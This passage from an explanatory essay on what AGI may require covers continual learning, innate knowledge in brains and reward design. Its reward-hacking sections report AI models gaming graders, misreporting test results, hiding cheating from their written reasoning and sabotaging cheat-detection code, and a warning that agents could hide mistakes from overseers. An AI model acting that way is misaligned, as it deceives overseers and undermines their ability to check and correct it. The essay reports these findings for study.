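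The most direct attack on forgetting came from Jessy Lin and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, in October 2025. They gave a language model a memory layer with about a million slots, of which each token uses only a few dozen. When the model learns a new fact, the method updates only the slots that matter for that fact and that the model seldom uses otherwise. It ranks them by

score = share of new uses × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

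B is the number of batches of ordinary text, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose B is 1,000 and two slots each account for 2 per cent of the uses while the model processes a new fact. If all 1,000 batches use the first slot, its score is 0.02 × ln(1) = 0, and the method does not change it. If only ten use the second, its score is 0.02 × ln(1,001/11), or about 0.09, which makes it a good place to store the fact.

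The researchers taught the model a set of new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. With sparse memory updates it fell by only 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The difference is impressive, but the model was small and the new material consisted of isolated facts. A slot in a lookup table may suit a fact much better than a skill, because learning a skill changes how a person handles many situations.

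Some of the progress has come from familiar methods. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that a model taught a new task by RL forgets less than one that reaches the same standard by copying worked solutions. RL strengthens answers that the model might already have given, so its behaviour changes less. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model turn each passage it read into study material and train on the result, with RL rewarding the rewrites that led to better answers later. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages alone. But it forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

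Continual learning therefore differs from the puzzles. Making language models bigger hasn't enabled them to retain what they learn after release. The most promising remedies so far are new but modest deep learning algorithms that keep gradient descent and most of the transformer. No developer has publicly shown one of them keeping a leading model up to date through months of work.

### Notes instead of new weights

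AGI might not need any of this if a model with frozen weights can write down what it learns. Astra mastered the games this way, since everything it learned about a game was in the text and reasoning that its harness saved.

Notes have advantages over changes to the weights. A person can read, correct or delete them, and a company can keep its customers' information separate without maintaining a copy of the model for each one. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier, because broad training and a context of a million tokens could cover most of what people learn on the job. He expected contexts to get longer and regarded lengthening them as an engineering problem.

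An agent that read and wrote 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context window in a five-day working week. After that, the agent or its software has to decide what to condense and what to drop, usually before anyone knows what will matter.

In a 2025 essay, Patel objected that people can't put some skills into words. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played either. However good the instructions became, no student would play well. The example is persuasive for music and much physical work, but less so for office work, where a procedure, a list of exceptions and a few past examples convey much of what is needed, and the model already has most of the general skills before it reads any instructions.

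Astra's results give a rough measure of what gets lost. At maximum effort, it scored 98.6 per cent when its earlier reasoning carried over and 62.7 per cent when it had only its own notes. These games take far less than a week, and an employee's first year would involve many more decisions about what to write down. Models may get better at these decisions, since developers can train note-taking with RL like any other skill, provided they can tell within a reasonable time which notes were useful.

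## How much of human intelligence is inherited

People need far less data than AI systems to learn a new skill, and one possible reason is that they are born knowing a lot. If so, anyone designing AGI directly has to supply that knowledge too, either by writing it into the program or by giving the program enough data to learn it. If people instead begin with little more than a good learning algorithm, a fairly short program might be able to learn what a child learns.

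### A brain that starts out mostly useless

Byrnes thinks each answer is right about a different part of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He means that the signals these parts produce are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning. These parts include the cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Together these two make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10 per cent. The parts that learn from scratch form what he calls the learning subsystem, whereas the innate circuits of the steering subsystem work from birth.

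Such circuits can be crude. Mice run from birds of prey because a brainstem circuit responds to a dark shape expanding in the upper part of their view. Humans may have an innate face detector that, according to *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, another of Byrnes's essays, responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Experience can adjust some of these circuits, but the adjustment can be as simple as changing one number, which is very different from learning a language. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises.

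Learning from scratch would still require genes to specify how neurons change with experience, how they turn inputs into outputs, how the regions connect, and how fast each region learns, so the brain wouldn't start as a blank slate. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would fit his hypothesis, though he doesn't expect this. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the learning system were too complicated for anyone to write.

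Neuroscientists rarely discuss the question in these terms. Byrnes has guessed where various groups stand, and he calls the result a caricature:

| View of the cortex | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| It learns from scratch | The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, explicitly; Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, probably; George Ellis and Mark Solms, nearly, in a 2017 book |
| It contains many specialised programs that evolved for particular jobs | The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker; Gary Marcus; probably Joshua Tenenbaum, who models human reasoning as probabilistic programs |
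| Evolution gave it useful starting weights | People who describe evolution as a kind of pretraining |

The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly indirect. If the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, as Mountcastle proposed, then the regions for vision and language presumably differ because they have learned from different inputs. A more specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random at small scales, partly because genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent connections. If it is, no gene can specify in advance what a particular granule cell will respond to, so the neurons that receive its signals have to learn what those signals mean. This is a good argument about the cerebellum but a weaker one about the cortex, because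 only some areas of the cortex have granule cells.

### Counting the genome's bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares this capacity to about an hour of streaming video.

A human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses. Recording which of 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. (The worm *C. elegans* has only about 7,000 synapses, and its genome could easily list them all.)

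This proves that human genes can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain. It does not prove that they contain only a 600,000th of what an adult knows, because the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information the brain stores. Suppose a trillion neurons form a grid in which each connects to its four nearest neighbours. Listing the connections would take an enormous number of bits, but the previous sentence specifies all of them. A list of random connections, on the other hand, can't be shortened, yet it contains no knowledge.

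In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of reading and recognition to estimate that an adult remembers about a billion bits, roughly a sixth of what the genome can hold. The estimate is very rough, but it shows that counting synapses could greatly overstate how much a person remembers.

The argument also does not rule out a rich inheritance. One per cent of the genome is nearly 8 megabytes, about as much text as a dozen novels. That is plenty of room for rules that make a brain expect objects to be solid or pay attention to faces.

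### An artificial genome

Zador and three colleagues tested how much ability a small genome can carry (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). They used a large network, with 636,010 parameters, that recognised handwritten digits. A small network, with 1,973 parameters, acted as its genome. The small network used the labels of any two neurons in the large one to calculate how strongly to connect them.

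The researchers trained the large network on digits for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then restarted the large one from the weights the small one generated. After 500 rounds of this, the large network got 94 per cent of digits right before any further training, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 98 per cent after full training. In the arcade game Beam Rider, a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network it generated produced nearly perfect play from the first game.

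A compact genome can therefore encode a specialised ability. But the networks with a genome only had a head start, and then learned no faster than networks that started with random weights. The genome from the digits even slowed learning on pictures of clothing. In a different experiment, a genome from colour photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters than those weights. Unlike this procedure, real evolution can't write what an animal has learned back into its genes. Because the experiments only show what a genome could hold, evidence for what the human genome does hold has to come from animals and infants.

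### Colts, mice and babies

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs burrows like those of its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea. Natural selection favours such abilities. Other things being equal, a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to reach 98 per cent.

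Most of these examples are compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis. Spiders have no cortex, and a colt may need only its brainstem and spinal cord to take its first steps. Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem. He cites the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who concluded in 2023 that the human cortex doesn't control eye, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

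Some of Zador's other examples are harder to classify. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, which Byrnes counts as part of the cortex, immediately begin to map the space. Zador interprets this to mean that the tendency to make maps is innate and each map is learned. Byrnes could accept that by treating the tendency as part of the learning algorithm. Both positions then involve a built-in structure that makes certain things easy to learn, but they disagree about how specific that structure is.

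Walking and burrowing also matter little to most definitions of AGI, but an innate understanding of objects, numbers and other people would matter much more. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have such an understanding, which they call core knowledge. Since babies can't answer questions, researchers measure how long babies look at things, assuming that they look longer at what surprises them.

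In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped on reaching it. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen. But Susan Rivera and colleagues found in 1999 that babies of about that age looked longer when the screen swung further even without a box, perhaps because they like to watch more movement.

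Even if the original interpretation is right, five-month-olds have had a long time to learn. Byrnes calculates that babies have been awake for 4 million seconds by the age of three months. Newborns provide better evidence, and in 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues reported that babies only a few days old looked longer at a picture when its number of objects matched the number of sounds they were hearing. But experiments on newborns are easy to misread. Two respected books stated as fact that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, yet newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. When a finding holds up, researchers still have to work out whether the cortex or the brainstem is responsible.

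*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) argued that AI needs the "start-up software" babies have, a basic understanding of physics and other minds. It deliberately took no position on whether people are born with this understanding or acquire it very early. The paper compared people with a DeepMind network on Frostbite, an Atari game about building an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The network had practised for about 924 hours and the person it was competing with for two, and Lake and colleagues attributed much of the difference to start-up software. Their advice is reasonable for an engineer who wants a program to learn quickly, but it leaves open whether someone has to write the start-up software or a good learner would acquire it in a few months.

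### The iron law and the free lunch

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby (2015) objected to the idea of a general learner, writing that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover. He argued that evolution instead bundled together many narrow programs, which he called idiot savants, for things such as spatial relations, contagion and other people's emotions. The architecture also needs a way to select which program to trust when they conflict. Tooby's example was being stuck halfway up a cliff, when the fear of falling interferes with the need to climb to safety.

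A theorem seems to support him. Suppose a program must predict the third square in a row of three from the first two. Each square is black or white, so there are eight possible rows. One program always predicts that the second colour will repeat, and another always predicts that it will change. If the first two squares are black, the third may be black or white, so each program is right about one of the two possible rows. The same is true of every other opening pair. Over all eight rows, each program scores 50 per cent, and so does any other program.

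David Wolpert proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Majumdar (2026) explains in *The Relativity of AGI* that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged equally over every possible problem, and concludes that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies a range of tasks.

In the real world, some problems are more common than others. If the third square matches the second nine times out of ten, a program that predicts a match scores 90 per cent and one that predicts the opposite scores 10 per cent.

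Moreover, almost all possible problems are noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rows of 1,000 black or white squares, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ computer programs shorter than 900 bits. Fewer than one row in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, therefore has a description even 10 per cent shorter than the row. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about belong to this tiny, structured minority. For such problems, a general preference for simple explanations, like AIXI's, is enough to make learning possible. Failures in worlds of pure noise, where nobody needs a learner to succeed, offset its success in the actual world.

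The theorem is therefore no obstacle to AGI, though it shows that a general learner needs some built-in assumptions. Tooby's law is the stronger claim that the trade-offs are severe in the real world. They can be, since a brain or a chip has limited capacity and a reflex that helps on a cliff may hurt elsewhere. But one learning algorithm can also produce many specialised skills in the same network, along with some ability to choose between them. If it does this well enough, Tooby could be right that intelligence is a bundle of narrow programs but wrong that people or evolution must design each one separately.

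### Does intelligence have a simple core?

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, drew on Tooby and Cosmides to argue that engineers would have to design much of the mind's complexity. He described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain the mind the way a single equation explains many physical events. In his view, each project seized on one idea, such as logic or parallel processing, and left out most of what makes people intelligent. He compared the parts of a mind to organs, since removing the heart stops the whole body from working rather than making it slightly less efficient.

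Byrnes argues nearly the opposite. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors had to deal with. He can see how a learner based on a few general principles might eventually do that, but not how a collection of special-purpose parts could. He also disputes the comparison with organs, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold down jobs. At least some of the brain's complicated structure must therefore be dispensable.

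The disagreement is partly about which parts of the brain's design are complex. Yudkowsky cited the cortex's 52 distinct areas per hemisphere, and a more recent map has 180. Byrnes regards such differences mainly as settings of one algorithm, which engineers could copy from neuroscientists if they turned out to matter. He accepts that the innate drives are complicated, but only up to a point. Jacob Cannell believes that the brain is a "universal learning machine" with much simpler drives. Byrnes suggested to him that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). That is far longer than a single principle would need, but very little code for a software company. Cannell thought the estimate sounded reasonable.

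### What transformers add

Transformers are the best evidence that a learner can do without much built-in knowledge. The same basic architecture can learn to produce text, images, music or a robot's movements, depending on its training data. Its designers did not build in a grammar or a concept of other minds. Yudkowsky's 2002 argument implies that such a uniform design should have disappointed its designers.

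Transformers also count against part of Zador's case. He suggested in 2019 that the hard part was building a machine that matched a mouse, and that human intelligence might then be only a small step away because modern humans evolved so recently. Transformer language models learned to write and reason without first matching a mouse's ability to move around.

Large amounts of training data can substitute for inherited structure. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared transformers with convolutional networks, whose design assumes that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. After training on about 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks. Children are closer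 to the first case, because they have too little experience to make up for missing assumptions, so a brain may be unable to replace inherited structure with data as a transformer can.

Language models also benefit from training data that human brains produced. If people are born expecting objects to be solid and other people to have intentions, their writing reflects these expectations, and a model can learn them from trillions of words. Transformers thus show that engineers don't need to program this knowledge by hand, but not whether evolution had to build it into human brains.

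Training a simple learner on what one child sees and hears would be a fairer test. Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues tried this in 2024 with 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at various times between the ages of six months and two years. Their network started with no knowledge of language or objects and learned to match common words with pictures. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So a child's experience can teach some vocabulary to a learner with no innate concepts. The experiment doesn't show that the same kind of learner could also learn to hold a simple conversation and guess what someone else wants, as two-year-olds can.

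## Whether a reward for general intelligence can be written down

Direct design also needs a reward function, however much the learner knows at the start. Researchers disagree about whether maximising a reward could produce general intelligence at all, and whether anyone can write useful rewards for work outside games, mathematics and code. They also disagree about whether a system trained on such a reward would pursue the goals its designers intended. If it didn't, AGI could be dangerous, but engineers could still build it.

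### Squirrels and pebbles

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich enough world can produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. It gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To do well, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Perception, movement, planning, memory and social skill all develop because they help it get food, without separate training for each.

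The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shapes, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and struggled to fit the solutions together. AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before the end, and it learned all these skills at once.

Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward may matter little. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected would need to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it could study the tides, persuade people to help, invent new machines or start a company to collect them. If this is right, designers don't need to find a special reward for intelligence, because many ordinary rewards would work in a world as complicated as the real one.

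Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, since nearly any ability can be said to help an animal get what it needs. The prediction about machines is more definite: powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. But Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles that began with random movements might never reach a beach, let alone learn to found a company.

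They answer that an agent can learn from much more than its reward, such as by predicting what it will see next or watching what others do. That is sensible, but it could mean that the agent learns mostly from prediction and uses the reward only for direction, much as today's reasoning models do.

Designers can also reward exploration itself. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, and DeepMind's first well-known Atari program scored zero. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens:

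bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f is a network with fixed random weights that turns the screen s into a list of numbers, and f̂ is a second network that learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits. In a new room, f might give (0.2, 0.9) and f̂ might give (0.2, 0.5), for a bonus of 0.16. After many visits, f̂ might give (0.2, 0.8), and the bonus falls to 0.01. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus by moving to new rooms, and it beat the average human score.

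Rewarding curiosity can also distract an agent. In a related experiment, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents in a maze for seeing things they had failed to predict. When they added a television that showed a random picture each time an agent changed the channel, the agents made much slower progress through the maze, because the pictures never became predictable and so kept earning them reward.

### Goals that one number cannot express

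A reward is a single number, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that one number can't always combine the several goals an intelligent agent has to balance. The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum. Suppose a driverless taxi has a fast style that scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a gentle style that scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a balanced style that scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced style always scores 4, and either the fast or the gentle style scores at least 5. No choice of weights favours the balanced style, although many passengers would prefer it.

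A designer could avoid this problem by making the reward the lower of the two scores, so the example shows a limitation of weighted sums, not of single-number rewards in general. Strict priorities are harder to represent. If comfort should only break ties between styles that are exactly equally safe, and safety can vary continuously, no single number can represent that ordering.

Goals that depend on the past pose another difficulty. RL usually assumes a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some simple tasks have no such reward. Their smallest interesting example has two situations and two actions. It can be pictured as an agent that passes through two rooms, each with a red button and a blue one, and has to press a different colour in each room.

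Let red earn a and blue earn b in the first room, and let red earn c and blue earn d in the second. The two acceptable ways of behaving then earn a + d and b + c, while the two unacceptable ways earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable ways can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The same problem arises if the task is to pick any direction on a grid and keep moving that way.

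Memory solves the button problem. If the agent's situation includes the colour it pressed first, the designer can give 1 point for pressing a different colour in the second room. Using several rewards at once also works. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that multiple rewards can always pick out a chosen set of fixed behaviours. For the buttons, the designer could count red and blue presses separately and require at least one of each.

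Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that takes a task in a small, fully described environment and either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers may therefore need to know where an agent will operate before they can write its reward, but an AGI would have to cope with environments nobody had specified in advance.

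Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed, is that maximising a sum of rewards can represent everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on them. Under their definitions, a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

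| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they tie | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better | A limit on average fuel use |
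| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priorities |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A step can make what follows matter less, but can't reverse which continuation is better | Pressing a different colour in the second room |

The fuel limit shows how an ordinary business goal can break an axiom. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible while using at most 50 litres a day on average. Plan A uses 50 litres and earns 500 dollars. Plan B earns 800 dollars but uses 60 litres, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm will follow its plan on a random half of days, and on the rest will use 40 litres and earn nothing. Plan A then averages 45 litres and 250 dollars, while B averages 50 litres and 400 dollars. Both plans are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B. No single reward can represent both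 choices.

These results show that the reward hypothesis is false for some goals that people have. They matter less for *Reward is enough*, whose argument requires only that some rewards produce general intelligence, not that every goal can be expressed as a reward. A designer can often approximate these goals with a single reward by adding memory or giving safety a very large weight. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, which dominate at different times, and that an agent with separate rewards could adapt faster when its priorities changed. Those are good reasons to use several rewards, but they don't prove that a single reward can't lead to AGI.

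### Rewards for work with no answer key

An agent also needs a reward that somebody can calculate. Mathematics and code have programs that check the answer, but medical advice and business plans don't. One recent substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, which a language model uses to grade the answer. The reward is

(weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

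If a patient asks about taking two drugs together, the rubric might give 5 points for saying that they interact, 3 for advising the patient to call a doctor, 2 for explaining the risk and 2 for not recommending a herbal cure. An answer that meets every criterion except explaining the risk scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. Training then uses GRPO, as it does in mathematics.

Rubrics can help in mathematics too, because a checker tests only the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the answer is right. It also cites an experiment in which combining checkers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than either alone.

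How well a rubric-based reward works depends heavily on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thousands of medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the grading. Among the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit from the weak grader, the share where all three checkers rejected that credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. In many of these cases the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one.

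With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked after 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. So useful rewards exist for questions with no answer key, at least when the grader is strong.

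But when judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No criterion in the training data had a negative weight, so an answer could gain by covering more points and probably lost little by adding a false one. HealthBench may have missed the decline because it uses rubrics too.

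Simple remedies help somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model can't rely on the same loophole every time. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best.

Some companies use what customers do as the reward instead:

- *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers and learns from sales. In a 160-day live test in two provinces, it improved results by 4.7 per cent in one and 8.7 per cent in the other, although the smaller gain was only just statistically significant.
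- In the live tests of a video recommender in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), rewards from users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.61 per cent. Rewards from a network that predicted their preferences raised it by 0.54 per cent.
- Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, trained its model on how people responded to its work. Users kept 2.28 per cent more of its edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

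These gains are modest, but they come from ordinary commercial work, where nobody could write a perfect checker. That work also produces many rewards fairly quickly. Founding a company, by contrast, produces one result after several years, and nobody has yet shown that RL can learn from rewards that rare. To train a model for such tasks, developers would have to reward intermediate steps using a grader's opinion, or hope that skills transfer from shorter tasks, as Amodei expects.

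### A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye

A grader's opinion and a customer's click only stand in for what the designer wants. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this as a simple equation:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of a grader's score that comes from things other than quality, such as length or flattery. If a clear answer has a true quality of 7 and no bias, and a rambling one has a quality of 6 and a bias of 2, the rambling one scores 8 to the clear one's 7, so training will favour it. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting such gaps between score and quality instead of doing what the designer wanted.

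*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn heart reactions from users. A second network predicted which messages would get a heart, based on past conversations. People often left a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one.

Suppose the reward is a helpfulness score plus the predicted chance of a heart. A good answer might earn 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Adding "Bye!" might lower its helpfulness to 0.55 but double the chance of a heart, for a total of 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, so training would favour the goodbye. The version the researchers trained hardest for hearts said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user typed only "ok" or gibberish.

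The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is helpful enough. With a minimum helpfulness score of 0.58, the goodbye in this example would earn nothing. That would probably fix this hack, but the helpfulness score also comes from a network that can be wrong.

More capable models find more elaborate hacks. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code. In one task, it was supposed to make a program faster but instead found and returned the answer the grader had already calculated. On a larger set of tasks where it couldn't see all the scoring code, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of runs.

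Agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reported passing all 47 tests of a skill for analysing contracts. In a clean environment without tools, the same skill passed 68.1 per cent of them. The researchers noticed the cheating because the agents had passed a test, included by accident, that no honest agent could pass. Graders can also look more reliable than they are. One grader agreed with people 80 per cent of the time on the small sample used to tune it, but only 52 per cent of the time on the full set.

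Hacks like these can limit a system's abilities, since an agent that copies an answer doesn't learn how to work it out. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to fix the ones they notice. A system that is good at both doing the work and hiding where it cheats is more dangerous.

### What imitation does for language models

Byrnes thinks this danger would be much worse in the kind of AGI he expects than in today's language models. In his view, language models behave acceptably largely because pretraining makes them imitate people. A person who hears an insult may learn to expect insults without starting to use them, but a language model's predictions about text become its own output. Because it was trained on text showing a great deal of ordinary, decent human behaviour, it tends to behave that way too. An agent that learned mainly from reward would lack this tendency, and might understand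 kindness but be kind only when that increased its reward.

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that the wrong reward would leave a powerful agent indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody knows the right one. Changing only the reward can completely change what the agent does, as in the Pac-Man example.

His example of a bad reward is one that punishes lying. The program can punish only the lies it detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Suppose an honest answer earns 6, a lie earns 10, and the penalty for a detected lie is 20. If the program detects half of all lies, lying earns 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 on average, and honesty earns more. If the agent learns to lie so well that the program detects only a tenth of its lies, lying earns 8 on average, which is more than honesty earns, so the reward has trained the agent to deceive more skilfully.

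In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a language model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it there.

Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on RL will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants a research field devoted to reward functions that combines AI with the study of how the brain's innate drives produce compassion, at least sometimes. He has only hypotheses so far about how those drives do this, and he acknowledges that there may be no reward that would make an AGI care about people. The case for such a field is still good, because anyone who builds the learner he describes will have to choose some reward.

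The claim about imitation is more open to dispute. A commenter on the essay argued that pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave, including bad ones, and that RL has always played a large part in selecting among them. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models partly on rewards from another model that judges their behaviour against written principles. If the commenter is right, people already have some practice at designing rewards for behaviour, although only for systems trained on an enormous amount of human text.

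A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports part of each argument. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in other ways too. In 12 per cent of attempts, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. Presumably the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Imitation therefore affects how a model generalises from its rewards, as Byrnes's argument implies, but it can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

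### Rewards that people can correct

In their 2025 essay on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network that people adjust through feedback, so designers wouldn't have to write a perfect reward in advance. A user who wanted to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent's advice raised the step count but left the user exhausted, the user would complain, and the network would learn to give more weight to sleep. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning from measurements.

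In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole planet. Silver and Sutton argue that people would show concern long before that, and that the reward would change in response. They compare this to the way people set goals for employees and revise the goals when somebody games them. They accept that changing the reward this way wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

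Revising the reward has clear advantages over fixing it in advance, and should catch mistakes like the goodbye problem, but only if somebody notices that something is wrong. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader's scores kept rising after the answers stopped improving, and only an independent check revealed the discrepancy. Byrnes warns that a capable agent could also anticipate the correction. If user complaints lower its future reward, it can gain by doing better work, but also by hiding its mistakes or talking the user out of complaining. Byrnes considers the proposal fundamentally doomed. That seems too confident for agents that people can easily check and switch off, but nobody has shown that the method would work on an agent that understood it and could hide things from its overseers.

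Building AGI doesn't require solving this problem. The pebble collector that invents machines and runs a company would meet most definitions of AGI even if it took every pebble from the world's beaches against everyone's wishes. If Silver and his colleagues are right that many different rewards can produce general intelligence, many bad rewards can produce it too. Byrnes expects companies to try to build AGI anyway, because an AI that could found and run a business for a dollar an hour would be extremely valuable.

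## Whether people or automated search will find what is missing

If AGI needs a learning algorithm that nobody has written yet, people might invent it, an automated search might discover it, or AI systems might find it by doing research. Byrnes expects people to invent it, as they invented the transformer. The computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks an automated search is more likely to find it first. Both wrote before ChatGPT, so later results can test their predictions.

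### What Byrnes doubts

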